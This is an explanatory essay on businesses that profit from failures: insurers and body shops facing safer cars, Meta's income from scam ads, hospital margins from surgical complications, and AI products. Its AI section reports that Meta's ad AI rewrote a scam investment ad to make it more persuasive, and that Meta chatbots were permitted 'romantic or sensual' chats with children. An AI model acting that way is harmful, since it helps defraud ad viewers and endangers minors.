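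The figures are easier to reconcile if the cost per mile applies only to driverless cars. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Dorn puts the car insurance market at $400 billion, so the average is at most about 13 cents a mile. Driverless cars could become much cheaper to insure while remaining too rare to shrink the market. Goldman's analysts write for investors, and the bank does business with both insurers and technology companies, so its interests don't clearly favor either.

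Insurers disagree about how much self-driving cars will change their business. Ajit Jain, who runs insurance at Berkshire Hathaway, GEICO's owner, said in May 2025 that the business would "change dramatically" once self-driving cars became a reality. He thought product liability insurance, which manufacturers buy, might replace much of what drivers buy now. Jain had no obvious reason to exaggerate a threat to his own company. Progressive, another large insurer, warns on its website that self-driving cars probably won't lower premiums and could even raise costs because repairs are expensive. That may prove right for a while, but it is also a convenient claim for an insurer to make to its customers.

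By 2018, actuaries, who calculate risks and prices for insurers, were taking seriously the possibility of a much smaller market. That year, a Casualty Actuarial Society task force advised the society's members to consider "potentially massive" reductions in the number of crashes, according to the society's article *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*. The task force also expected claims to move from drivers' policies to product liability. Insurers that cover only households might lose that business, while those that also sell product liability policies could keep some of it.

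If these forecasts are right, most of today's executives have little to fear personally. If premiums keep growing until 2035 or 2040, many of them will have retired before the market shrinks. Until then, they can profit when claims fall faster than prices.

Competition could shorten that period. Lemonade, an insurer that prices some policies by how people drive, recently began rewarding customers for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, citing "far fewer accidents". Despite its name, the system is driver assistance, and a human still has to supervise it. (Drivers may also use it mostly on easy roads, so software may not deserve all the credit for the missing accidents.)

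Suppose a typical customer in the earlier example pays $1,000 and costs the insurer $700 in claims. If better software cuts those claims to $420, a competitor could offer a policy for $800, spend 25% of that on expenses and still make $180, compared with $50 before. Another could charge $700 and make $105. Insurers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about $600. An insurer that kept its prices high to protect its income would lose its safest customers first.

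## Collision repair: claims data and company filings

Unlike an insurer, a body shop loses money as soon as crashes become rarer, so collision repair is one of the most likely places to find resistance to safer cars. Repair revenue fell sharply in 2025, but safer cars probably explain only a small part of the drop. The fights that one leading parts distributor describes to its investors are over who gets the remaining repairs.

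A crash brings income to several businesses. The body shop sells labor, paint and replacement parts. Carmakers supply many of the parts, and distributors such as LKQ sell cheaper copies and parts from wrecked cars. LKQ's revenue was $13.7 billion in 2025. Software firms handle the estimates and claims. One of these firms, CCC, connects more than 35,000 businesses, including insurers, repairers and carmakers (CCC, 2026).

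Repair shops and vehicle recyclers don't always want the same thing. When a car would cost too much to repair, the insurer declares it a total loss and pays the owner what it was worth. The repair shop loses the job, and a recycler gets a car to take apart. According to LKQ's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), recyclers generally want laws that class more damaged cars as salvage, and repair shops may oppose them.

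### Fewer repairs at a slightly higher price

Repair revenue is the number of repairs multiplied by the average cost of each. The number of repairs depends mostly on claim frequency, the number of insurance claims per insured vehicle per year. If claim frequency falls by 30% and the average cost rises by 20%, revenue falls by 16%, because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. The average cost would have to rise by 43% to keep revenue level.

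According to CCC's *Crash Course 2026* (2026), claims for repairable cars fell 9.7% in 2025, while the average repair bill rose only 1.7%, to $4,818. These figures imply that spending on insured repairs fell by about 8%.

Part of the decline in claims was unrelated to crashes. Comprehensive insurance covers damage from causes such as hail, theft and floods. Those claims fell 16.1% in a year with fewer hailstorms, fewer stolen cars and no hurricanes on the Gulf or East coasts. Excluding comprehensive claims, the number of repairable claims fell 8%.

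Insurers also declared total losses on a record 23.1% of claims, up from 22.3%. That change alone would reduce the number of repairs by only about 1%. One cause of the high total-loss rate is the age of the cars. Insurers write off about 10% of damaged cars that are up to three years old, but 45% of those that are 13 or older, and the average vehicle on American roads is now 12.8 years old.

Collision claims, which cover crash damage to the customer's own car, had been falling for longer. Drivers made 1.37 million of them in the first quarter of 2025, 13.8% fewer than a year earlier, according to CollisionWeek's *Collision Claims and Losses Continued Down Trend in First Quarter* (2025). In the fourth quarter, claims were down more than 11% from a year earlier, the eleventh year-over-year decline in a row, according to CollisionWeek's *Collision Coverage Claims Were Down Over 11% in Fourth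 Quarter of 2025* (2026).

### Why driver assistance raises the average bill

Driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, rely on sensors that are expensive to replace. After a repair, a technician often has to calibrate them so that the system can judge distances correctly. In CCC's data, 28.3% of repair estimates included a calibration in 2025, up from 21.8% in 2024. The number of estimates with a calibration rose by about 17%, not the 30% that CCC reports, because there were fewer estimates overall.

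*How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) reports a comparison by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which belongs to IIHS, the insurers' safety institute. The study compares otherwise identical cars from model years 2017 to 2022, with and without a package of driver assistance features.

| Type of insurance | Number of claims | Average cost of a claim | Total cost of claims |
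|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (the customer's own car) | About 10% lower | About 10% higher | About 5% lower |
| Property damage liability (the car the customer hits) | Almost 40% lower | 15% higher | Almost 30% lower |

(The rounded collision figures imply a fall in total cost of only 1%, so the exact changes must have been a little more favorable.)

Moore's explanation for the 15% is that the systems mostly prevent low-speed crashes, so the crashes that still happen are more serious on average. Expensive sensors can't explain it, because liability insurance pays for the other car, and a driver with automatic braking is no more likely than anyone else to hit a car that has them.

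Suppose a shop repairs eight cars for $3,000 each and two for $10,000 each. It takes in $44,000, an average of $4,400 per car. If automatic braking prevents three of the cheaper crashes, revenue falls to $35,000, but the average bill rises 14% to $5,000 even though no repair costs more than before.

A higher average bill can therefore mean that a shop is losing work. The total cost of claims is a better guide to what repairers could lose, although it includes payments for written-off cars. By Moore's figures, repairers would lose a little work on cars with driver assistance and much more on the cars that these vehicles would otherwise have hit.

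The national figures for 2025 don't quite match this pattern. Excluding comprehensive claims, the average number of parts per repair fell from 13.6 to 13.0 and labor fell by 0.8 hours, whereas the average job should have grown if only small jobs had disappeared. CCC suggests that the growing share of total losses may be hiding the effect of more complicated cars. Repairers were probably losing some of their biggest jobs to write-offs, as well as losing small ones.

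### How much of the decline is due to safety

Driver assistance spreads too slowly to explain most of the decline. Americans bought about 16.2 million new cars and light trucks in 2025, or 5.5% of the nearly 296 million vehicles on the road. If every one of them had the full package and replaced a vehicle that had none of it, then by Moore's figures collision claims would fall by about 0.5% in a year and property damage liability claims by about 2%.

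New cars cover more miles than old ones, which would raise both estimates somewhat. But many new cars lack the full package, and some of the cars they replace already had part of it. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* describes research from the same institute showing that cars with only automatic emergency braking have 13% fewer property damage claims. If every new car had just that, liability claims would fall by about 0.7% a year. The fleet has also been aging, with 12 million fewer vehicles up to six years old than in 2020.

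The main rival explanation is that people crash about as often as before but make fewer claims. In *Understanding the Decline in Collision Volumes*, a column for the trade magazine FenderBender, Williams points out that police-reported crashes were flat or down by up to 3% in 2025, while repairable claims fell about 10%. He estimates that higher premiums after a claim can cost a driver $3,600 to $6,000 over three to five years.

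A driver with $2,000 of damage and a $1,000 deductible (the part of the bill the customer pays) would get only $1,000 from the insurer, so at Williams's prices, making the claim would be a bad deal. Williams is a consultant who advises body shops on how to attract customers, so his explanation makes his advice more valuable. But CCC's data support his explanation. The share of repairable collision claims with deductibles of $1,000 or more rose by over six percentage points in two years. In a 2025 J.D. Power survey, 7% of car insurance customers said they had avoided making a claim for fear of higher premiums.

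Property damage liability claims help to separate the two explanations. The claimant is usually someone whose car another driver hit, who pays no deductible and has little reason not to file. CCC considers these claims the least affected by drivers' choices. They fell 7.6% per insured car in the two years to mid-2025, or almost 4% a year. If they track the true number of crashes, fewer crashes explain about half of the 8% fall in repairable claims. Even if every new car had the full package, driver assistance would explain only about a quarter of that fall.

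This estimate is rough. The true fall in crashes may be smaller, because more drivers are now uninsured and a crash caused by an uninsured driver produces no liability claim. Crashes can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to technology. Axios reports that traffic deaths fell 6.7% in 2025, but they had risen sharply during the pandemic, when people drove more recklessly, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

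The first half of 2026 also fits poorly with a decline driven by technology. Cars with driver assistance replace older ones every year, so their effect should keep growing. But the first-quarter fall in collision claims was the smallest in two years, according to CollisionWeek's *Collision Coverage Losses Rose in First Quarter of 2026* (2026). CollisionWeek's *LKQ North America Returns to Growth as Alternative Parts Utilization Tops 40%* (2026) reported LKQ's estimate that repairable claims were down only 1% to 3% in the second quarter. LKQ (2026) also noted in its second-quarter results that insurance premiums were falling in May and June, which would give drivers less reason to save money by raising their deductibles.

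GEICO's collision and property damage claim frequencies both rose by 3% to 5% in the first half of 2026, and its underwriting profit fell 45% in the second quarter, according to CollisionWeek's *GEICO Second-Quarter Underwriting Earnings Fall 45.4% as Claim Frequency Increases Accelerate* (2026). Cheaper insurance might explain the extra collision claims but not the extra property damage claims, because those claimants don't pay a deductible. GEICO's customers may have crashed more often, or GEICO may have taken on riskier customers.

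### What LKQ tells its investors

LKQ tells investors in its annual report, "Our business depends on vehicle accidents, mechanical failures and routine maintenance." It warns that if carmakers install accident-avoidance systems, by choice or because the law requires them, crashes could become fewer and less severe, which "could have a material adverse effect on our business." It also notes that mild winters and bans on using phones while driving could reduce accidents.

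LKQ buys wrecked cars and sells their parts, so crashes supply it with stock as well as customers. But public companies have to disclose their main risks, and LKQ also lists wars, tariffs and the price of scrap metal. The warning is good evidence that LKQ depends on crashes, but not that it has tried to keep automatic braking out of cars.

In 2025, the company's North American revenue from parts and services fell 2.5% to $5.33 billion, mainly because of fewer repairable claims and stronger competition. The segment's profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other items fell 13%, from $940 million to $814 million. More than a quarter of that drop occurred because a one-time legal settlement had raised profit in 2024, and tariffs also reduced margins. Even so, profit fell much faster than revenue, which is common for companies with fixed costs such as warehouses and delivery trucks.

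On a call with investors about the second quarter of 2025, LKQ's managers sounded calmer than the company did in its legal warning. They said driver assistance would reduce accidents slightly in the long run, according to a Chinese-language summary in StatementDog's *LKQ Corp (LKQ) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They still expected the market for collision parts to grow over the next ten years, because parts were becoming more complex and expensive. Executives have a reason to reassure investors, but if LKQ's managers believe their forecast, they have little reason to spend money fighting automatic braking.

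### A forecast that was too fast

Other forecasters expected the decline to come much sooner. In *Will autonomous vehicles put the brakes on the collision parts business?*, a 2017 paper for the consulting firm KPMG, Mayor, Dubner and colleagues predicted that carmakers' revenue from collision parts would fall from $5.6 billion in 2015 to $2.7 billion in 2030. They thought crash rates could fall by more than 60% over that period, while the average repair would cost about 10% more after inflation.

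The forecasters' timetable depended on broad adoption of fully autonomous vehicles beginning in 2025, but in late 2026 driverless cars are still mostly robotaxis in a limited number of cities. They also expected fewer of the remaining crashes to end in a total loss, but the share of total losses has reached a record high. They were right that repairs would become more expensive. Moore cites official figures showing that repair prices have risen more than 40% since 2020, much faster than inflation.

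The forecast implies that revenue will fall by an average of 4.7% a year. Spending on insured repairs fell faster than that in 2025, but more because of weather and the cost of insurance than because of self-driving cars.

Mayor and colleagues also showed that collision parts brought in less than 3% of carmakers' revenue but 10% to 20% of their operating profit. Even so, by 2017, 20 carmakers had promised to make automatic braking standard by 2022, whereas a simple version of the theory would predict that they would be slow to prevent crashes. They later fought a stricter federal rule on automatic braking.

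Competition probably explains the promise. A car needed automatic braking to get IIHS's top safety rating, so a carmaker that left it out risked losing sales immediately. The parts it might have sold after future crashes would have brought in less money than those sales, and only over many years.

### Fighting over the repairs that remain

Mayor and colleagues advised carmakers to cut the costs of their parts business and look for income elsewhere, for example by selling insurance with the car. They also suggested that carmakers could keep more of the parts business by certifying safety-critical parts to work with the rest of the car's systems, so that only original parts would be valid replacements. This could make repaired cars safer and would also shut out distributors such as LKQ.

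LKQ says carmakers already restrict competition in several ways and are doing so more often. Some put software in parts to stop anyone from reusing them in another car. Some certify repair shops only if they use original parts. Carmakers also patent the designs of parts, and LKQ has challenged some of those patents while paying royalties on others.

Data may matter even more, because a modern car can wirelessly alert its manufacturer to a crash, and the manufacturer can direct the driver to one of its own dealers before an independent shop knows about the crash. The REPAIR Act, a bill in Congress, would require carmakers to give owners and the independent shops they choose access to the data needed for repairs.

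Supporting such a law is adaptation, not resistance in the sense used here. The law would help independent shops keep earning from cars that crash less often, and it would not remove automatic braking from any car or delay its introduction. LKQ has adapted in other ways too, and now owns a business that provides mobile and remote diagnostics.

A campaign to make insurers pay for calibration would also be adaptation. It would even give body shops a stake in the spread of driver assistance, since they can charge for calibrating each new sensor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, these fees give repairers a modest share of the new technology's proceeds.

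So far, calibration fees have replaced very little of the revenue lost from repairs. A shop that did 100 repairs in 2024, at the average price of about $4,740, would have lost almost ten repairs in 2025 if it followed the national trend. Those repairs were worth about $46,000. The same shop would have done about 22 calibrations in 2024 and 26 in 2025. If it charged $500 for each, the increase would have brought in about $1,900, or 4% of what it lost. Some shops keep only part of the fee because they pay outside specialists to do the calibrations.

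Calibration matters for safety because a badly aimed camera may not detect the car ahead. Whoever pays the bill, usually the insurer or the driver, has a financial reason to skip it. Repairers, in this case, earn more when the safety technology works properly.

LKQ's disputes with carmakers are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. An association of body shops could still have lobbied against automatic braking, but it would have had trouble stopping it. Mayor and colleagues counted more than 35,000 body shops in the United States, and Olson's reasoning suggests that most of them would leave others to pay for a campaign. Driver assistance also spreads through millions of separate car sales, which a local shop cannot influence.

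An owner of a dealership and two body shops told KPMG in 2017 that repair jobs were down 10% to 15% among vehicles with driver assistance. The owner expected the trade to be "decimated" within 15 to 20 years and was already planning to leave it.

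## Firms that are paid for their own failures

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns money from fraudulent advertisements and decides which ones to block. That gives it far more control over its source of income than a body shop has, since a body shop can't stop carmakers from fitting automatic brakes. Meta's software already spots many likely fraudsters. The company makes a business decision about how strictly to use that software, and internal documents show in unusual detail how it did so.

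Jeff Horwitz of Reuters first described the documents in November 2025, in a series collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue. Scam ads with clear signs of fraud, a narrower group, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that it showed people 15 billion of these ads a day, which works out to about $1.28 in revenue per thousand ads shown.

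Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a better figure. A Meta security policy manager, Rima Amin, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have supplied 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). On revenue of $164.5 billion, that is $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion, not far below the $7 billion in the documents, so the dispute is mostly about the other $9 billion.

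### How Meta acted on suspicion

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. If it is lower but the advertiser still looks suspicious, the advertiser can bid but has to pay more to win, which Meta calls a "penalty bid".

Meta's 95% threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans. But if the software's estimates are accurate, 19 out of every 20 advertisers rated at exactly 95% are fraudsters. Meta therefore treats one wrongful ban as about as bad as letting 19 fraudsters keep advertising at a higher price.

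The penalty means Meta earns more per ad from suspected scammers but sells them fewer ads. If it raises their prices by 30% and they buy 20% fewer ads, Meta earns 4% more from them (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If they buy 40% fewer, it earns 22% less. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. Meta therefore seems to have given up some money to reduce fraud, though probably less than it would have lost by banning the same advertisers.

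Meta's treatment of repeat offenders is harder to explain as caution. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open with more than 500 strikes. Big advertisers run more ads and will get more strikes by chance, but 500 strikes should leave little doubt that most of these accounts were breaking Meta's rules.

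### What enforcement was allowed to cost

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That amount included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

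The scam ads with the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, about 26 times the team's $135 million limit on lost revenue. The team could still have blocked more than $135 million worth of these ads, because another advertiser usually takes the space when Meta blocks an ad. If replacements recovered 90% of the lost revenue, the team could have blocked $1.35 billion worth before reaching the limit. Outsiders can't tell how much the limit restricted the team without knowing how much revenue Meta recovers.

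Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. It earned about $7 billion a year from such ads, enough to recover the fine in about seven weeks. In November 2024, staff wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and that leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that this was company policy.

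Meta's executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. But a growing company can cut the share without losing much of the money. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). At $200 billion, a 7.3% share would be $14.6 billion, only 12% less than 10.1% of 2024 revenue.

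Meta went slowly partly because a sudden drop in income could upset its business projections. This is the kind of reliance on existing income that Tullock described.

Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. The fall in reports is some evidence of progress, but Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which may have discouraged some people from reporting scams.

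### "The revenue impact is too high"

Meta took in $18.4 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of it came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Staff then wrote that Meta had asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

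In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of violating ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's large Chinese agency partners. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, after checking whether colleagues who worked on ad growth would object. Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

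This exchange is better evidence for the theory than the $16 billion estimate because it shows someone rejecting a colleague's proposal for a specific anti-fraud measure and giving the lost income as the reason. Studies of police tickets have to infer such a motive from patterns in the data.

### Delaying identity checks

Many regulators want platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Reuters reported that Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. Meta put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, which would be $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. It chose a "reactive only" approach, meaning it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

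Meta staff wrote a "playbook" for holding off such laws. The company would offer a voluntary scheme a year before it expected regulation and ask for time to see whether the scheme worked. After six months, Meta would verify "new and risky" advertisers. If the government imposed universal verification anyway, Meta would ask for an extension.

In Japan, Meta staff repeated regulators' searches of the company's public ad library and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading because it also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But staff also described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists."

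Meta's conduct meets the definition of resistance, because the company worked to delay a reform and its staff recorded the cost as a reason. Stone disputed this and said verification was "not a silver bullet". It is less clear how far the resistance succeeded. A Meta lobbyist claimed credit for persuading Hong Kong's financial regulators to relax verification rules, but the regulators said they had no power to impose such rules. Japan never required universal verification, but nobody has shown that the cleaner search results were the reason.

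Taiwan overcame the resistance with larger penalties. It threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads have since fallen 96%, although it also built its own AI system to scan for them. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Meta's algorithms then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

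### Regulators and courts since the leak

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and from 55% in 2024. The other 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. This is a large change from the policy in the documents, and it came after months of bad publicity and pressure from several governments.

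On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide revenue, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). On revenue of $200 billion, that would be $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion Meta once expected to pay. Meta rejects the findings and can still contest them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is considering a rule that would require ad platforms to combat fake ads, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026).

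Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta over scam advertisements in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to do so. Horwitz and Paul's *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (2026) reports that the state wants Meta to pay penalties, compensate consumers and give up its gains. Meta calls the state's suit "unfounded".

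Section 230, a federal law that broadly protects web companies from lawsuits over what other people post, could still shield Meta in the Santa Clara case, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. But the law doesn't block every claim. In an older case, a judge let users argue that Meta had broken promises in its terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*.

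### What a surgical complication is worth to a hospital

Hospitals can also earn money from failures that their own staff might have prevented. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) covers all 34,256 inpatient surgical discharges in 2010 from a nonprofit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. The patient had at least one complication after surgery in 1,820 of these cases (5.3%).

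The main measure was the contribution margin, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with each patient, such as drugs and supplies. It leaves out fixed costs, such as the building.

| Who paid | Share of patients | Margin without complications | Margin with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | 40% | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare, the federal program mainly for people 65 and over | 45% | $1,880 | $3,629 |
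| All patients | 100% | $7,642 | $15,726 |

Complications reduced the margin on patients who paid for themselves or had Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, but these patients made up only a tenth of the total.

In Harvard's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013), privately insured patients with complications brought hospitals 3.3 times the margin of those without, before fixed costs. The article called this "330% higher", but it is 230% higher. Once the researchers included fixed costs, complications turned an average gain of $1,013 per patient into a loss of $6,422.

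The right measure depends on whether the hospital has empty beds. A hospital with empty beds pays for the building and much of its staff anyway, so a patient who stays longer brings in extra money at little extra cost. According to Cardiovascular Business, Eappen and colleagues argued that most American hospitals were in this position. In a full hospital, a patient with complications takes up a bed that someone else could use. That patient contributes about 2.06 times as much as one without complications, so if the patient stays more than about 2.06 times as long, the hospital makes less than it would by filling the bed with patients without complications.

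Other studies appear to contradict this result, but at least one of them agrees with it once fixed costs are excluded. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* examined 276 bowel operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and assumed that Medicare paid for all of them. With fixed costs included, complications turned an average gain of $131 into a loss of $12,528. Subtracting only variable costs gives a contribution margin of about $14,700 without complications ($23,231 in payments minus $8,535 in costs) and $17,800 with them ($35,651 minus $17,848). In both studies, then, complications raise the contribution margin but lower the margin after fixed costs. Patients with complications also stayed more than twice as long, so a full hospital might have gained nothing from the complications.

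*From morbidity reduction to cost-effectiveness*, a study of liver surgery, similarly found that payments rose after major complications but costs rose more, which reduced median profit by €6,640.

Sicker patients and riskier operations bring more complications and often higher payments, so the association between complications and contribution margin in the southern hospitals probably wasn't entirely causal. If it had been, preventing a fifth of the complications would have cost the group about $2.9 million in contribution margin, assuming the freed beds stayed empty.

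Sunil Eappen, the study's lead author, said that the payment system "perversely penalized" hospitals for reducing harm. The study didn't test whether any hospital had responded by doing less to prevent complications. Surgeons have strong reasons to avoid them, including concern for their patients and fear of lawsuits. A hospital group, Texas Health Resources, helped carry out the research, which suggests that it wasn't trying to protect the income from complications.

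### When Medicare changed what it paid for

Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case, and a complication can move a patient into a higher-paying category. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for certain complications that hospitals could reasonably have prevented, including some infections from catheters.

Studies of Medicare's decision to stop paying hospitals extra for treating certain conditions acquired in their care found mixed results. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) followed 398 hospitals and found no measurable effect on infection rates, which were already falling. *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) used a different set of hospitals and found faster improvement in two kinds of catheter infection, but not in bedsores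 or injuries from falls. Hospitals stood to lose little money under the policy, because many patients had other illnesses that qualified them for the higher payment anyway.

Medicare normally pays a hospital again when a patient is readmitted soon after discharge. Since October 2012, it has penalized hospitals with too many readmissions by cutting their payments for other Medicare patients as well, by up to 1% at first and up to 3% later. A hospital could therefore lose more from the penalty than it earned from the extra readmissions.

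*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) found that readmission rates fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015 for the conditions the program first covered, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. Much of the improvement came after Congress passed the law in 2010 but before the penalties began, which suggests that hospitals acted in anticipation of them.

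The true improvement was probably smaller. Around the same time, Medicare began accepting more diagnoses on each claim, which made patients look sicker and risk-adjusted readmission rates look better. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) estimated that correcting for this roughly halves the decline in readmissions for the targeted conditions. The program may also have harmed patients. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, though they could not establish that the program was the cause, and other researchers disagree.

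Medicare's experience suggests that hospitals respond to financial incentives, but it doesn't show that they had been protecting the income they earned from complications. A penalty for readmissions can lead a hospital to have nurses telephone patients after discharge, because the calls now save it money, even if nobody had ever blocked the calls to keep readmissions high.

To match the evidence on Meta, a researcher would need something like a memo in which a hospital executive rejects an infection-control program because it would reduce revenue. Margins can only show that rejecting the program would make financial sense. But leaked documents may be unrepresentative, because people tend to leak the ones that look worst. Reuters saw only part of what Meta's staff wrote, and hospitals may have similar documents that nobody has leaked.

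### AI products that earn from harm

Meta's advertising business also provides some of the best evidence on AI products. In November 2025 Horwitz placed test ads that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered AI-generated versions, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system." The tool suggested running all the versions and spending more on whichever performed best. A safer tool would have refused to improve the ad, and Meta would have earned less if the advertiser then spent less.

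Courts have not settled whether Meta has to pay for such mistakes. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage of a case in which its AI had allegedly written part of a fraudulent investment ad. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped make the false statements, the claims were really about securities fraud, and a federal law barred the investors from bringing them under state law. The investors had relied on the same argument, that Meta helped make the statements, to get past Section 230. Two similar cases failed in July. Rhode Island's lawsuit also alleges that Meta helped create and refine scam ads (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*),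 but it relies on a consumer protection law.

Some AI products exist mainly for harmful use. "Nudify" apps make fake nude images of real people without their consent. The apps' makers have no reason to prevent the harm, because these images are what they sell. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Senator Ron Wyden and others (2026) cites AI Forensics research that linked 444 connected apps to more than 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms since January 2026. Some of the apps revealed what they could do only to people who came from an ad. Meta bans these ads but earns money from those it misses, as it does with scams. The letter gives no revenue figure, so it doesn't show whether Meta depends on that money.

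A chatbot company may hold back on safety to keep people talking. Meta's internal rules once allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters asked about the rules in August 2025, Meta called the examples in them erroneous and removed them. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If their account is right, the desire for engagement influenced decisions about safety, but neither their account nor the rules show that the harmful conversations produced any particular income.

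A company that sells access to a general AI model must decide how sure it has to be that a customer is a criminal before it cuts off a paying account, much as Meta did with its 95% rule. An internal limit on how much revenue its misuse team could give up would be strong evidence that income affected the choice, but the mere fact that some criminals pay for AI is not.

AI sellers might also earn from ordinary mistakes if customers pay for every attempt. Suppose an AI agent charges $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time. A customer who keeps trying until it works will need two attempts on average and pay $4. In general:

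expected payment per finished task = price per attempt ÷ chance of success

If the agent's success rate rises to 80%, the customer needs 1.25 attempts on average and pays $2.50. If each attempt costs the seller $1.50 in computing, its profit per finished task falls from $1.00 to about $0.63, so the seller appears to lose by making its product more reliable.

But a customer who was willing to pay $4 for a finished task should accept a higher price per attempt from a more reliable agent. At $3.20 per attempt, the customer still pays $4 per finished task, and the seller's profit rises to about $2.13. Reliability could also win customers from competitors. The seller gains from failures only if customers can't judge how reliable the agent is or can't easily switch to another one. There seems to be no public evidence that an AI company has kept a product unreliable in order to sell more attempts.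 Under a flat monthly subscription, the seller has a reason to reduce failures, because it pays for the computing each time a customer has to try again.

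## Driverless cars: what cities would lose and who has opposed them

For more than a decade, researchers have warned that driverless cars would cost American governments money, because software doesn't speed or drive drunk. No city seems to have publicly opposed the cars for that reason. Most groups that have fought them stand to lose wages, business or authority rather than income from unsafe driving. Trial lawyers are the main exception, since they earn money from crashes.

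### What the forecasters expected

Brookings made an early version of the argument in 2015. It thought governments would gain more than they lost, but its estimate of $10 billion a year in savings assumes that crashes end completely. Waymo's cars still have injury crashes, though far fewer than human drivers do.

The magazine Governing asked the 25 largest US cities what they earned from cars, and the total was nearly $5 billion in fiscal 2016, or about $129 per resident (*How Driverless Cars Could Be a Big Problem for Cities*). Much of this came from parking fees, fuel taxes and registration fees, which drivers pay without doing anything wrong. Traffic citations brought in an average of $8.5 million per city, or about 4% of the total, but Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C., each reported around $100 million or more from traffic cameras.

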